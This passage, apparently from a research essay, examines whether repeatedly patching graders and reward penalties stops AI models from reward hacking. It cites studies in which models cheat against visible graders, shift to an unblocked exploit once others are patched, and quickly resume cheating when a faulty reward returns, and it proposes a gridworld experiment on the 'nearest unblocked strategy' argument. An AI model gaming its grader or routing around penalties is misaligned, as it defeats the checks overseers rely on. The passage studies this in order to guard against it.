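|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate, protected workspace | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Patches by a weaker model can hold against a stronger one, which is evidence that such patches have some use. But the gains shrink quickly, and an attacker that can read the grader still wins most of the time. An assistant that plans using its own objective would be in that attacker's position, because it would know exactly what each penalty covers.

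Repairing the grader repeatedly also worked better than repairing it once. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks before making a single repair, with the same checks on honest solutions, Opus 5 cheated successfully in 83.3% of attempts with the code visible. Some weaknesses became apparent only after an earlier repair. Without any checks on the repairs, repeated repair lowered cheating further, to 57.5%, but it also lowered honest success, to 71.2%.

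Other studies repeat the patching without moving to a stronger system. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) patches written criteria for scoring language-model answers. After the first patch, an attacker still found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, which a second round then patched. Over all the rewrites, patching cut the average lead of a fresh exploit over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01.

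*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from patching tests for AI agents. Patches reduced the success of the original exploits to almost zero, but a renewed search still found major loopholes in some of the tests. Four tests with a sounder design kept the agent well separated from the grader and scored its work by fixed rules. Three rounds of patching and renewed attack removed most of the cheating in these four, which again suggests that good basic design matters more than the number of patches.

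A patched reward can also stop a model's cheating without removing its ability to cheat, so the cheating may return if a later gap appears. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers blocked two of the three kinds of exploit that a model had learned, and its cheating shifted to the third. In another test, 80 training steps with a correct reward nearly stopped the cheating. When they restored the faulty reward, regular cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 for a model starting fresh.

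Liu and colleagues, who patched simulated regulations for up to 100 rounds, also ran their experiment on models of different sizes. Models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters each rediscovered 52% of the historical loopholes, while the larger main model rediscovered 61%. But each model started with the unpatched rules, so no model was tested against patches that had stopped a weaker one.

### The missing experiment

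A direct test could start from Yang and colleagues' grid and proceed as follows:

1. Train an assistant that can only push boxes to maximize the user's empowerment. People who don't know what later assistants will be able to do write a penalty for each harm they see.
2. Retrain and patch until the assistant's behaviour stops changing and it harms bystanders in fewer than 5% of fresh layouts.
3. Keep the penalties, give the assistant its next ability, retrain it, and measure the harm before anyone writes a new penalty.
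4. Patch again to the same standard and move on to the next ability.

The stopping rule in step 2 has some theoretical support. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a guarantee for repaired rewards that takes effect once the resulting policy stops changing. The guarantee applies to the policies available at the time, and the experiment would show how much of that protection remains after the assistant gains a new ability.

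A separate series should keep the assistants' abilities fixed and increase training or planning, which can also make an optimizer stronger. Unpatched assistants should go through the same stages for comparison. If harm falls as ability increases even without patches, as it did in part of the original experiment, a low rate of harm after step 3 is weak evidence that the penalties worked. Another group of assistants could use the joint-empowerment objective, to compare a better measure with a list of penalties.

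The measure of harm must not depend on the penalties. It could combine the number of goals the bystander reaches with the bystander's influence when no assistant is present, and cover a second bystander whom no penalty mentions. People who haven't seen the penalties could judge whether each new harm has the same effect as an old one, which would test whether the substitutes are "near".

If the nearest unblocked strategy argument is correct, harm should return after most increases in the assistant's ability, often as a variation on something already penalized, and the number of new patches needed should not fall toward zero. The argument would be weaker if the patches made in the first two or three stages were enough for all the later ones. If harm returned in forms unlike any earlier harm, patching would still be unreliable, but for a different reason.

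Detecting a rise in harm from 5% to 15% would take roughly 200 layouts per stage. With four stages, five rounds of patching in each and three minutes of training per layout, one series would need about 200 hours on a single graphics card. Repeating the series with different random starting points would multiply that time, but it would still take little computing.

A patient designer could list everything the assistant can do in a grid, so success there would not show that patching works in a rich domain. A harder test would put language-model agents in a simulated office with email, calendars and door permissions. Influence would be harder to measure there, though Ellis and colleagues cite work that estimated the effective empowerment of language-model agents on web tasks. The agents would also have to learn by trial and error against the patched score, because imitating selected text, as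 the coding assistant did, would not reward them for finding a way around a penalty.
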